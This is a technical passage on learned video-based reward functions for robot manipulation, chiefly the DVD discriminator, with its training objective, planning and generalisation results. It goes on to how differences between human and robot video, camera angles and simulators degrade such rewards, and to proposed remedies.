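DVD has two parts. The first is a video encoder, which turns a clip into a list of numbers, its features. The encoder had already trained on the whole of Something-Something version 2, and Chen and colleagues froze its weights. The second part is a small comparison network, which takes the features of two clips and outputs the score. With f for the encoder and g for the comparison network, the score for clips a and b is

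R(a, b) = g(f(a), f(b))

and training changes only g. Stanford AI Lab's *Reward Isn't Free*, a blog post by one of DVD's inventors, says that they trained DVD from scratch. That can be true only of the comparison network, because the published code of Chen and colleagues includes a pretrained Something-Something encoder and an option to use it.

Each training example is a triplet: an anchor clip, another clip of the same task and a clip of a different task. For each of the three, the program draws from the robot data with probability 0.5 and from the human data otherwise. The exception is an anchor whose task has no robot clips, in which case the same-task clip is always human. The objective is

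J = E[ log R(anchor, same) + log(1 − R(anchor, different)) ]

If DVD gives the same-task pair a score of 0.9 and the different-task pair a score of 0.2, the triplet contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33, to J. A network that gave both pairs 0.5 would get −1.39, and a perfect one would get 0, the highest possible value. Training should therefore maximise J, although Chen and colleagues write that they minimise it, which must be a slip. Minimising J would push the same-task score towards 0 and the different-task score towards 1, which would reward the robot for doing the wrong task.

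In this example, the network learns more from the different-task pair, because its score is further from the right answer. If the last step turns a logit u into the score 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), the slope of the first term with respect to its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The slope of the second term, for the different-task pair, is −0.2, which is twice as large in magnitude.

Without the even split between robot and human data, the network would rarely train on robot clips. An example command in the code uses three robot tasks with 60 clips each, for a total of 180. Six human tasks with roughly 1,600 clips each would total nearly 10,000, so fewer than 2% of clips drawn at random would show a robot. With the split, half do, and each robot clip is drawn about fifty times as often as each human clip. The network could easily memorise so few robot clips, which is one reason to keep the comparison network small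 and the encoder frozen.

The split also keeps the network from scoring a pair by checking whether both clips contain a robot arm, a shortcut that would work if same-task pairs always came from the same source. The exception for tasks without robot clips brings back a little of this problem. A human anchor from such a task can be paired with a robot clip only as a different-task example, so training can push the network to lower its score for all human-robot pairs. This should do little harm during planning, where every pair has one human clip and one robot clip, because lowering all the scores equally doesn't change which is highest.

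Chen and colleagues made the robot clips with a planner that had access to the true reward, and they call the results "very imperfect trajectories". They advise anyone who needs better demonstrations to script the arm's motion.

The different-task clip shows another task, not a failed attempt at the anchor's task, so DVD's training, like the classifier's, never directly requires it to tell a closed drawer from a half-closed one. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, makes a related point about rewards based on task similarity: two states can look alike across bodies or scenes but differ in whether the task is complete.

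### How the score relates to a class probability

A same-task score seems quite different from a class probability, but for the tasks in DVD's training data the two are closely related. Suppose there are K equally common training tasks, and let qₖ(a) be the probability that clip a shows task k. If two clips are independent draws, the probability that they show the same task is

S = Σₖ qₖ(a) qₖ(b)

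Among random pairs, there would be K − 1 different-task pairs for every same-task pair. DVD's training has one of each, which multiplies the odds of "same" by K − 1. An ideal network would therefore output

R = (K − 1)S / [(K − 1)S + 1 − S]

With six tasks, R is 0.5 when S is 1/6, the chance level, and 0.83 when S is 0.5. If the human clip unmistakably shows closing, its probability is 1 for closing and 0 for everything else, so S is the probability that the robot clip shows closing. Because R always rises with S, an ideal DVD would then rank robot clips in the same order as an ideal classifier limited to the same K tasks.

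Any advantage DVD has on these tasks must therefore come from real networks being imperfect or from the choice of tasks. The robot clips may help the comparison network learn which features still matter when an arm replaces a hand. Using fewer tasks also reduces competition between labels.

The formula doesn't cover tasks outside the training data. For those tasks, the comparison network needs to have learned a rule for comparing features that also works on features it wasn't trained to compare.

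### Planning from one human clip

Chen and colleagues use DVD with visual model predictive control. In their simulated tests, the planner draws 100 random sequences of 20 actions, and DVD scores each sequence's predicted video against the user's human clip. The planner then picks one of the five highest-scoring sequences at random, and the arm carries it out. This process repeats twice, each time from the arm's new position, for a total of 60 frames.

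This planner is simpler than the full cross-entropy method. The example planning command in the code sets refitting rounds to zero, so the planner draws one batch and never narrows the search. Choosing at random among the best five probably gives some protection against a single bad prediction that scores highly.

Switching to another task requires only another human clip. The reward function doesn't need retraining, and neither does the prediction model, because it learned from random movements. In principle the clip can also show details that a template leaves out, such as which object to move, but the training labels are still templates, so training may teach the network to ignore the object.

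### New scenes

The simulated scene has a robot arm, a drawer, a faucet and a cup in front of a coffee machine. The three target tasks are closing the drawer, pushing the cup away from the camera and turning the faucet to the right. Chen and colleagues ran 3 seeds of 100 trials for each task, so an average over the tasks covers 900 trials.

To test whether DVD generalises to new environments, its developers trained it on robot clips of the three target tasks in the original scene, then tested it in three altered scenes. Adding human clips to the training data raised the success rate in the altered scenes by about 20 percentage points. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (2023) gives DVD's results for each scene and also tests random actions.

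| Scene | DVD | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 25.6% |
| New colours | 62.3% | 25.1% |
| New colours and viewpoint | 53.8% | 22.2% |
| New colours, viewpoint and object arrangement | 39.6% | 18.2% |

These tasks are easy enough that random actions often succeed, so a 40% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. DVD still does much better than random actions in every scene, but its lead falls from 40 percentage points to 21 as the scene changes more. Most of the drop is in the last two rows, where the camera has moved.

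The scenes were new to the reward function but not to the video prediction model, which Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes of random movement in the scene where they tested the robot. At ten seconds per episode, a physical arm would need to move randomly for more than a day in each new kitchen before it could plan anything. The result therefore supports the claim that a reward function trained in one scene can still rank predicted videos of another, but not the broader claim that the robot works in new scenes.

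### Tasks without robot data

To test task generalisation in the original scene, Chen and colleagues trained DVD on robot clips of other tasks but none of the target tasks. With no human clips, the robot succeeded in 32.7% of attempts, only about seven points above random actions. Adding human clips from 3, 6, 9 and 12 tasks raised the success rate to 41.9%, 44.1%, 55.1% and 46.0% respectively.

Human clips clearly help, because the smallest of these gains is nine points and the standard error of each average is less than two. The effect of adding more tasks is less clear. The change in success rate from three to six tasks is too small to distinguish from chance, but going from nine to twelve lowers the rate by nine points, which is too much to attribute to chance variation in the trials.

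The nine-point difference could, however, be due to luck in training. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* notes that Chen and colleagues' seeds are repeated evaluations, whereas its own results average over four separate training runs. The standard deviations across those four runs were mostly around 10 points or more. DVD might vary less, since the policies in that paper are of a different kind, but a nine-point difference between two trained networks may be weak evidence about the effect of the number of tasks.

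The drop between nine and twelve human tasks seems more likely to come from three unhelpful added tasks, or from a lucky result for the nine-task network, than from the mix of training pairs. DVD has to score pairs of one human clip and one robot clip during planning, and these mixed pairs make up a smaller share of the same-task pairs in training as the number of human tasks grows. If three of the human tasks also have robot clips, and the program draws evenly among the tasks, the share is 50% with three human tasks, 38% with six, 33% with nine and 31% with twelve, so it hardly changes between nine and twelve. The average over all four human mixtures, 46.8%, perhaps gives the best estimate of the benefit, which is 14 points over robot clips alone rather than the 22 points at the peak.

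### Which parts of DVD had not met the tasks

The robot data and the comparison network's training data excluded these target tasks, which Chen and colleagues describe as unseen. But the encoder had trained on all of Something-Something, including the classes closest to the target tasks, so its features could already separate the target actions before the comparison network started training. A stricter test would also remove the target labels from the encoder's training data.

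The encoder alone is quite useful as a reward. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* compared human and robot clips directly by the angle between their features, with no comparison network. With the paper's own controller, which doesn't plan with predicted video, the robot succeeded in 44.8% of attempts across the four scenes, against 22.8% for random actions. The rate rose to 61.0% when DVD's comparison network, trained only on human clips, compared the clips instead. The pretrained features alone thus provided more than half of the improvement over random actions. The comparison network added 16 points, but the size of its contribution is uncertain because the 44.8% and 61.0% figures each have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

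The experiment shows transfer from labelled human actions to a robot, not an ability to recognise actions that nobody has labelled. That is still useful, because a large labelled dataset of human actions already exists, and using it to teach a robot tasks for which it has no robot data would save a great deal of work.

### How many failures are the planner's

A robot can fail because the reward scores the wrong clip highest or because the planner never generates a good one. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* helps separate these causes by using DVD's score with a different controller, ViP.

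ViP has a library of the robot's own recorded clips and a policy that can imitate any of them. It uses DVD to score every library clip against a given human clip, averages the features of the highest-scoring 1%, and passes the average to the policy. The policy then chooses an action at each step from the current camera image. DVD therefore scores real recordings of whole attempts rather than short predicted clips. The policy's training data came from arms moving through three random points, so the library contains no deliberate demonstrations of the tasks.

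The table shows success rates averaged over the four scenes and three target tasks. The first column describes the robot clips in DVD's training data, which also included human clips in every case.

| Robot clips | DVD with predicted video | DVD with ViP's policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| Other tasks | 44.9% | 56.8% |
| Target tasks | 55.2% | 73.3% |

ViP gets results 12 to 24 points higher with the same kind of score. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* attributes this to comparing the human clip with the full robot trajectory and to avoiding generated video. Either would make the score more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. ViP's policy can also correct its motion after each new image, which Chen and colleagues' arm can't do within a 20-frame piece. Much of DVD's failure rate in the original experiments comes from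 sources other than the comparison network.

ViP is also faster than DVD's original planner, taking less than one second per attempt instead of more than 16. The features of ViP's library clips are computed in advance, whereas DVD's planner has to generate a video for each candidate.

The first row matters most to anyone who hopes to use human video alone. With the original planner, DVD needed robot clips and was only 14 points above chance without them. With ViP, robot clips of other tasks made no clear difference, and the version without any did slightly better. Short pieces of a motion are presumably harder to recognise, so the network needs more examples of how the robot looks when moving. However, the human clips in these reruns came from classes related to the target tasks, so they may have included the target actions themselves, which would make the comparison easier than in Chen and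 colleagues' test of unseen tasks.

ViP's experiments also support averaging several good matches instead of executing only the best one. The policy's success rate dropped when it imitated only the highest-scoring library clip. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* suggests that the network can misjudge the top-scoring robot clip, and that averaging many good matches dilutes the error. Averaging too many clips lowers the success rate again because it includes worse matches.

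A harder test used a simulated kitchen, where the robot had to work out from the human clip whether to open a microwave, a hinged door or a sliding door. For this test, ViP used its own similarity measure, which is trained on Something-Something to bring clips with the same label closer together and so has much the same aim as DVD. The first comparison in the table uses robot demonstrations picked at random, and the second uses a correct one picked by hand.

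| Task, from the left camera | Random demonstration | ViP's choice | Correct demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the hinged door | 22.5% | 69.4% | 83.2% |
| Open the sliding door | 29.8% | 41.7% | 99.2% |
| Open the microwave | 13.5% | 25.1% | 43.0% |

The policy could open the sliding door almost every time if it imitated the correct demonstration, so most failures on that task come from choosing the wrong one. From the right camera, success with the microwave was 6.6%, slightly below the 8.5% for random choice. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* attributes this to the training labels, which group all clips of opening something together, whatever the object. The human clip contains the missing information, but a network trained on these labels learns to discard much of it. This weakness doesn't show in DVD's tabletop scenes, because the drawer is the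 only thing in them that can be closed.

### DVD against the action classifier

Chen and colleagues compared DVD with the 174-way classifier from *Concept2Robot*. DVD did better in simulation. They also tested both on a physical WidowX200, a small robot arm, in an unfamiliar environment, giving DVD a single human clip as its instruction. When its training data included human clips from six tasks, DVD succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts in one set of trials and 14 of 20 in the other. When trained only on robot data, it succeeded in 5 to 8 of 20. The classifier succeeded in 4 of 20, and random actions succeeded in 5 of 20.

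With only 20 attempts, a result of 13 successes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. If two rewards were equally good, a gap at least as large as 13 to 8 would still appear about one time in ten. The combined results are stronger evidence for using human clips. Rewards trained with them succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, against at most 16 of 40 without them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in eighty comparisons. The simulated results, which have many more trials, agree.

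The classifier succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. That rules out a very high rate, but it doesn't establish that the classifier was worse than random actions, or that it was no better. The trials also don't show that comparing two videos works better than classifying one, because DVD had trained on robot clips and the classifier hadn't. The fairest comparison on the physical robot is between the two versions of DVD, because they differ only in the human clips used for training.

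Yang and colleagues reran both methods in 2024 to compare them with their own video-language reward. They used the simulated scenes from the DVD experiments but added a fourth target task, pushing the cup from left to right, and redefined the faucet task as moving the handle. DVD's robot clips showed three other tasks: opening the drawer, pushing the cup from right to left, and poking the cup so lightly that it hardly moves. The human clips first showed these three tasks and then others that were neither training nor target tasks for the robot. Yang and colleagues ran all the tests in the original scene, with 3 seeds of 100 trials for each task.

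| Reward and its training data | Chen and colleagues, three tasks | Yang and colleagues, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DVD, robot clips only | 32.7% | 19.0% |
| DVD, with 3 human tasks | 41.9% | 28.3% |
| DVD, with 6 human tasks | 44.1% | 31.9% |
| DVD, with 9 human tasks | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| DVD, with 12 human tasks | 46.0% | Not tested |
| Classifier, human clips only | Not tested here | 33.8% |
| Random actions | Not tested here | 15.3% |

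DVD's success rates are 12 to 15 points lower throughout, at least partly because the tasks differ. But going from no human tasks to nine raises the success rate by 21 points in the rerun and 22 in the original, so a second team has reproduced the main finding about human clips. The rerun stops at nine tasks, so it can't show whether the drop at twelve was a fluke.

The ranking of the two methods held up less well. The plain classifier, which used no robot clips, beat DVD with three human tasks by more than five points, roughly matched DVD with six (the standard error of the difference was nearly two points), and lost to DVD with nine by six points. DVD's robot data gave it an advantage only when combined with many human tasks. With robot clips alone, DVD did hardly better than random actions, perhaps because three tasks in one scene are too few to train the comparison network to judge whether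 two clips show the same task.

Yang and colleagues also changed the planner. They used a newer prediction model, FitVid, to generate 300 candidate videos of the full 60 frames, then executed the highest-scoring sequence in one go. They argue that this also suits DVD, because comparing a third of an attempt with a complete human action could give inaccurate scores. But 60 frames is longer than any clip DVD was trained on, so the change probably favours their classifier, just as Chen and colleagues' short clips favoured DVD.

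The rerun measures fairly directly how well each reward ranks candidates. If random actions succeed in 15% of attempts, about 45 of the 300 candidates would succeed on average, although the number must vary greatly between tasks. A perfect reward would nearly always rank one of these first if the predicted videos were accurate. The classifier's first choice succeeded about one time in three, and the best DVD's first choice succeeded two times in five. Both did much better than random choice but fell far short of a perfect reward.

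These success rates also depend on lenient definitions of success. In the rerun, the drawer starts open at a position of 0.07 and counts as closed below 0.05, so the arm only has to push it a little under a third of the way. A reward that responded to the arm moving the drawer inwards would do well on this test even if it gave no further credit for shutting the drawer.

Comparing the two methods without robot data helps separate the effect of that data from the effect of the method. In the 2023 rerun, DVD trained on human clips alone got 43.0% in the original scene, 17 points above random actions. In the 2024 rerun, the classifier, also trained without robot data, was 18.5 points above random actions in the same scene. The target tasks and planners differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. But it is consistent with the formula for an ideal discriminator, which implies that,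 with the same kind of training data, comparing a robot clip with a clear human example should rank candidates similarly to using a classifier's probability for that action.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether DVD's older encoder limited its performance. They replaced it with the encoder from their video-language model, which had trained on Something-Something with the object names included, and DVD's success rate fell. The original encoder's features may be easier for a small comparison network to use because that encoder uses 3D convolutions, while the replacement processes frames as separate images.

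## How the reward breaks when robot video looks unlike human video

Videos in the Something-Something dataset show human hands handling objects in ordinary rooms, while robot video shows a metal gripper, usually over a bare table and often in a simulator. This visual domain gap harms the reward when it shifts the scores of some attempts more than others and so changes their ranking.

The correlation r between the scores and the true quality of the attempts roughly measures this damage. Suppose each score is the attempt's quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed. The variance of the noise is then 1/r² − 1 times the variance of the quality. If a planner scores 100 random attempts and picks the one with the highest score, that attempt is on average about 2.5r standard deviations better than a typical one. The gain is 2.2 standard deviations when r is 0.87, 1.0 when r is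 0.40 and only 0.1 when r is 0.05. These figures are only a guide, because attempts often either succeed or fail, so their quality isn't normally distributed.

A reward can also depend so much on the scene that the choice of task hardly matters. Chen and colleagues noticed that with the 174-way classifier Shao and colleagues used, the robot often pushed the cup away from the camera, whichever task they specified. It therefore did well at the cup task, but fell at least 40 percentage points behind DVD at closing the drawer and 30 points behind at turning the faucet. DVD had a similar fault when trained only on robot clips of other tasks. The robot then closed the drawer in 67% of attempts but turned the faucet in only 1%, compared with 9% for random actions. An average over several tasks can hide this failure.

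### What differs between the two kinds of video

A conspicuous robot arm can raise the scores of labels about tools, as in the earlier example, where the probability of a push fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The arm also removes some evidence, because a two-fingered gripper looks much the same whether it is holding an object or only touching it, while the shape of a person's fingers may help to distinguish the two.

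Some rewards depend too heavily on where the arm is. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained a real arm to fold a cloth. They used Value-Implicit Pretraining, a reward model that learned from human video to measure how close an image is to a goal image. In one run, the robot skipped the first corner of the cloth, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stopped. The gripper was where a good fold would end, but the cloth was still flat.

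The effect of the camera angle is partly geometric. If an object moves a distance d at an angle θ to the camera's line of sight, the length of the motion in the image is proportional to d sin θ. A sideways push is fully visible, a push at 30 degrees to the line of sight looks half as long, and a push straight towards the camera is hard to see.

Moving the camera can change which label is correct, so an engineer who moves it has to check the label too. Seen from the opposite side of the table, a push from left to right becomes a push from right to left, and a good classifier should give the original label a low score. Six of the 68 simulated tasks mention left, right or the camera, and eight more use "behind" or "in front of".

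A static background is the same in every attempt, so much of its effect should cancel out when attempts are compared. The effect of loose objects on the table doesn't cancel, because the arm may knock one over in one attempt and miss them all in the next. Similarly, a simulator's flat textures and odd lighting affect every attempt, but its physics errors affect only some. Canberk added an experiment in MuJoCo, a physics engine, after finding that objects in the household simulator iGibson didn't interact quite accurately. If a badly simulated object jumped into the gripper, the classifier might score the clip highly for grasping, and a search would then favour whatever motion caused the jump.

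Timing matters because robots often move more slowly than people. Spacing a fixed number of frames evenly across the whole attempt removes much of this difference, since a slow push and a fast one then produce similar frames. However, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *LARY*, a benchmark of how well visual features represent actions, that even spacing often gives features that hardly respond to motion. Their videos come from many sources with different frame rates and speeds, so they choose frames by the amount of motion. Even spacing worked best in Canberk's grasping test, so the right choice probably depends on the footage.

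Nie and colleagues also trained small networks to work out a robot arm's movements from two images. When the images were 30 frames apart instead of 5, the mean squared error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 with features from V-JEPA 2, and from 0.04 to 0.62 with features from the image generator FLUX.2-dev. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because a longer gap contains more movements. But the features that were best at 5 frames became the worst of the general-purpose visual features at 30, so a change in timing can change which network makes the best reward.

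Planning with predicted video adds another difference, because a prediction model builds each new image on its own earlier output and errors accumulate. These errors also vary between candidates, since a motion through empty space is easier to predict than a collision. Generating an image only after every fourth action can limit the errors, as it reduces a 60-frame attempt to 15 images. As the comparison with ViP suggested, some of DVD's failures probably came from scoring short predicted clips instead of full recordings.

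### Cameras, simulators and backgrounds in a small study

Canberk measured several of these effects with VideoMAE. The study reads like a student project report. It covers only two actions and two objects, and it does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate error bars. But it compares the classifier's scores with success, with no planner or policy in between.

Canberk scripted a robot to push and grasp objects, with small random changes that made some attempts fail, and recorded the attempts from five cameras. The table shows how strongly the logit correlated with success when the robot grasped a banana.

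| Camera | iGibson | MuJoCo, dark wood | MuJoCo, light wood | MuJoCo, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Above | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Robot's own view | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Low, from the side | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The iGibson results fit the camera geometry. For grasping, the low camera was roughly at right angles to the gripper's motion and had by far the highest correlation. The overhead camera was nearly useless, probably because a successful grasp ends with a lift, which is hard to see from directly above. The overhead camera did much better on pushes across a table, which are easy to see from above, with correlations of 0.60 for a banana and 0.51 for a box. The low camera was still the best for both, at 0.71 and 0.73.

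In iGibson, the logit correlated with success more strongly than the probability did in all fifteen combinations of camera and task. For grasping, the difference was greatest in the robot's own view (0.40 against 0.05). The arm probably fills much of that picture, which would raise the scores of labels about tools. The advantage didn't carry over to MuJoCo. On the light wood and white backgrounds, the probability had the stronger correlation in six of ten comparisons, including those for the best camera (0.65 against 0.48 on light wood, and 0.72 against 0.59 on white). On dark wood, the two measures have identical published figures for every camera, which looks like a copying error. Canberk's general advice to use the logit therefore rests mainly on the iGibson results.

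The best camera also changed. In MuJoCo, it was the right-hand camera on dark wood and white, and the low camera on light wood. Canberk writes that the left view was best in MuJoCo, but that view's correlations are close to zero, so "left" is probably a slip for "right". The change in results between simulators can't be attributed to rendering alone. Canberk mentions the lack of a table, the robot's shadows and the background pattern as possible causes.

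Changing only the background raised the low camera's correlation from 0.14 to 0.48. If there were 50 attempts on each background, this difference would be just under two standard errors, so it may be partly chance. The background could also have a real effect, even though it stayed the same within each set of attempts, because a yellow banana or a grey gripper stands out more against some surfaces than others. Canberk suspects that simpler backgrounds work better, but the figures don't clearly support this. In MuJoCo, dark wood gave the highest correlation and plain white the second highest.

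### Training with a new camera or extra objects

With enough attempts, a robot may be able to learn even from a reward that correlates weakly with success. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the camera angle or adding distracting objects in the *Concept2Robot* scenes. The table gives the success rate after each change and the difference from the original scene in percentage points.

| Change and task | Classifier's score as reward | Video-language reward |
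|---|---|---|
| New camera: pushing a box from left to right | 86% (−5) | 91% (+5) |
| New camera: pushing a box onto a book | 54% (−37) | 81% (−12) |
| New camera: moving a book up | 89% (−6) | 97% (−2) |
| New camera: moving a book down | 95% (−5) | 100% (0) |
| Distractors: pushing a box from left to right | 37% (−54) | 66% (−20) |
| Distractors: pushing a box onto a book | 39% (−52) | 61% (−32) |
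| Distractors: moving a box away from a box | 53% (−44) | 99% (+2) |
| Distractors: moving a box closer to a box | 71% (−19) | 91% (+4) |

These results are evidence about the reward only if the policies were trained under the changed conditions. The reward is used only during training, so if a policy trained in the original scene failed in a changed one, the fault would lie in the policy's own image network. Yang and colleagues don't say outright whether they retrained the policies. It seems they did, because their caption describes the rewards as "trained with different viewpoints or distractor objects" and they present the experiment as a test of the reward's robustness.

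The results also suggest that the policies were retrained in the changed scenes. With the distractors, the classifier's policies lost 42 points on average, while the others lost only 12. Without retraining, the unfamiliar images should have harmed both sets about equally, because both rewards trained policies in the same way. The classifier's score is therefore probably responsible for most of the drop. Policies trained in the changed scenes with a hand-written reward would help confirm this by showing how much harder the scenes make the task itself, but Yang and colleagues don't report any.

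The new camera clearly hurt performance on only one of the four tasks, pushing a box onto a book, where the loss was 37 points. The losses of five or six points on the other three are hard to distinguish from chance with 100 trials per task. The box task may have suffered more because a box behind a book can look much like a box on top of it from some angles, while the other tasks need only a visible movement in one direction. Some tolerance of camera angle is to be expected, since Something-Something's clips come from more than a thousand people filming in their own way.

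Distracting objects did more harm than the new camera on the two tasks common to both tests, and the losses of 19 to 54 points are all too large to be due to chance. Human clips of single actions probably give a network little practice at ignoring other objects within the arm's reach. The missing object names probably add to the losses.

### Newer video networks on robot footage

Better networks have narrowed some parts of the gap. Nie and colleagues sorted 692,297 human clips and 538,423 robot clips into a shared list of 145 actions, then trained a small classifier on top of each of several frozen networks. With V-JEPA 2, accuracy was 80% on human clips and 70% on robot clips. With DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, it was 76% and 69%. These classifiers were trained on labelled robot clips, so the results don't measure how well a classifier trained only on people would do,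 but they suggest that the pretrained features contain much of the information needed to recognise a robot's actions. The remaining difference may have causes other than the robot's appearance, because the human clips come from six datasets and the robot clips from one, and one set may be harder to classify.

The gap can be much larger when a system compresses the features. Nie and colleagues trained one model on internet video of human, robot and other motion, using DINOv3's features to summarise the change between frames in a small code. A classifier using this code scored 64% on human clips and 27% on robot clips. With a larger code, the figures were 70% and 64%. The smaller code seems to have discarded details that mattered much more for classifying robot clips than human clips.

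*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) examines which parts of an image a network uses, comparing a released video generator with two versions trained further on human video. None had trained on robot data. The original model spread its attention over edges and background. Further training within single videos moved the attention to the arm, and training across videos moved it to the hand and the object. An area-under-the-curve score, where 0.5 normally means chance, rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on human frames and from 0.65 to 0.74 on robot frames. Training on human video can therefore improve what a network attends to in robot video, though the improvement here was about a third as large as on human frames.

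Camera placement is still a problem for reward models in late 2026. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The models were newer than the action classifiers, and most could follow a written task. For each step in a video, they had to predict whether the robot was getting closer to completing the task or further away. The measure, Macro-F1, gives equal weight to both directions, so a model can't score well by always predicting progress.

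More than a third of the single-camera views hid some or all of the evidence needed to judge the task. When Liang and colleagues replaced a clear view with one of these views of the same robot attempt, Macro-F1 fell for nearly every model. ProcVLM-2B's score fell from 0.469 to 0.407. On views that showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of images still indicated progress. None of the models could flag a view as insufficient. A softmax classifier has the same limitation, because its 174 probabilities add up to one even if the arm blocks the whole picture.

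A model can rank attempts wrongly even when the view is clear. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two real attempts to open a drawer, which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, graded from video. The model gave two out of five to the attempt that opened the drawer and five out of five to the one in which the gripper missed the handle.

### What each remedy needs and recovers

Choosing a better camera is the easiest remedy. In Canberk's iGibson grasps, it turned a nearly useless score into a good one. It requires no training data, but somebody has to find the right camera, for instance by recording a few dozen attempts, labelling them by hand and calculating the correlations. Canberk suggests two shortcuts, which are to place the camera at right angles to the expected motion or to choose the view whose first frame looks most like the first frames of Something-Something clips. The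 MuJoCo results suggest that the first shortcut is not always reliable, and Canberk did not test the second.

Canberk also suggests using all the cameras in a simulator and taking the highest score for each attempt. This is risky because a search could exploit whichever camera happened to overrate an attempt. The published correlations for this maximum don't show whether the method avoids that problem. In 11 of 12 cases they are identical to those of the best single camera, so they probably show how well that camera would do if one already knew which it was.

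Some newer models can combine several views. In Liang and colleagues' tests, adding two cameras raised Macro-F1 from 0.384 to 0.483 for Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B and from 0.506 to 0.548 for SOLE-R1-8B. Both have a separate input for each camera. Flora-Rewarder-27B received the views tiled into one picture, and its score fell slightly, from 0.541 to 0.524. An action classifier has only one video input, so tiling the views would probably hurt its performance too. Averaging its scores from separate cameras seems safer, although poor views would make the average less accurate than the score from a good view alone.

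Switching from the probability to the logit takes no extra work, but it can also make results worse, as it did in MuJoCo. The attempts recorded for choosing a camera can also be used to test whether the switch helps.

Adding robot clips to the training data takes more work but does more to correct the score itself. DVD needs few of them. Success in the altered scenes fell only slightly when Chen and colleagues cut the number from 120 clips per task to 20. Half of their clips came from a rearranged version of the training scene. The program also rotated every training clip by up to 15 degrees and cropped it at random, so the network trained on more varied images than the number of clips suggests. For the physical arm, most of the data collection in a new scene was for the video prediction model, which needed about 75 hours of unattended random movement, while the reward needed 160 scripted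 clips.

Accuracy on held-out clips that resemble the training clips doesn't show whether such training has closed the gap between human and robot video. DVD reached 99% accuracy on held-out clips when Chen and colleagues trained it only on robot video, and 89% when they added human videos of twelve tasks. The robot-only version had an easier test, with three tasks and familiar scenery. The version trained with human clips was better at scoring new scenes and tasks.

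Yang and colleagues use robot clips to align features across humans and robots. Training pulls together the features of clips that show the same task, whether a human or a robot performs it, and pushes the others apart. Across the original simulated scene and three altered ones, their reward beat the next best by more than 28 percentage points on average. They trained it on 560 robot clips per task, including failed attempts, while DVD used 120. The whole gain can't be attributed to the alignment, because they tested the effect of the failed attempts separately but not that of the alignment.

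Another approach changes the video instead of the network. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Watching: Physical Imitation of Manipulation Skills from Human Videos*, translate each frame of a human demonstration into an image of a robot. The translation network doesn't need matched pairs of human and robot images. For each task, it trained on 398 to 1,056 human frames and 1,220 to 4,007 frames of a robot moving randomly.

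Translation can remove information that the reward needs. In one set of translated images, the red cube that the person was pushing disappeared. To avoid relying on every pixel, Xiong and colleagues use a second network to find a few keypoints marking the positions of the arm and the object. Their reward is higher when the robot's keypoints, and their changes between frames, are close to those at some moment in the translated demonstration. They compared this with two rewards based on classifiers that recognise images of the finished task, one using real robot images and the other using translated images. The table shows success rates over ten test episodes per task.

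| Task | Classifier, 35 real robot videos | Classifier, 15 translated human videos | Keypoints, 1 translated human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Sliding | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Closing a drawer | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Making coffee | 50% | 40% | 70% |

Ten episodes are too few to compare methods on one task, but the averages of 70%, 50% and 86% suggest that translation hurt performance somewhat and that keypoints more than made up for the loss. The keypoint reward used a different translation network from the translated classifier, so some of its advantage may come from better images. The method is also limited, because the objects started in the same places every time and the person had to hold an arm in poses similar to the robot's. A Something-Something classifier would need the opposite translation, from robot video to human video,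 and a cube that vanished in translation would do just as much harm.

Verghese and Atkeson leave the arm out of the score altogether. They train a network on human videos of one task to predict how points on the relevant objects will move next. When the robot attempts the task, a tracker follows the same kind of points. The reward at step t is

rₜ = Σ max(cos(predicted motion, observed motion), 0), summed over the tracked points

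If the network predicts that a point on a microwave door will move three pixels to the right and it moves two pixels right and two up, the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual motion is 0.71. A point that moves the opposite way adds nothing to the reward. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. This method gave no reward because the door hadn't moved, while Value-Implicit Pretraining gave some reward for the motion alone.

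Verghese and Atkeson started from a policy trained on ten demonstrations and let it practise on a real robot arm for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes.

| Task | Before practice | Object-motion reward | Value-Implicit Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Practice with Value-Implicit Pretraining made the robot worse at all three tasks, so a reward that transfers badly from human video can be worse than no reward. The comparison somewhat favours the object-motion reward, because its network was trained specifically for each task, while Value-Implicit Pretraining is a general-purpose model that takes a goal image. The object-motion reward depends on separate systems to find, outline and track the objects, and an error in any of these systems would affect the score. The cosine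 does not depend on how far a point moves, so opening the door by one centimetre in a step earns the same reward as opening it by ten.

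## Scoring robot video against a sentence

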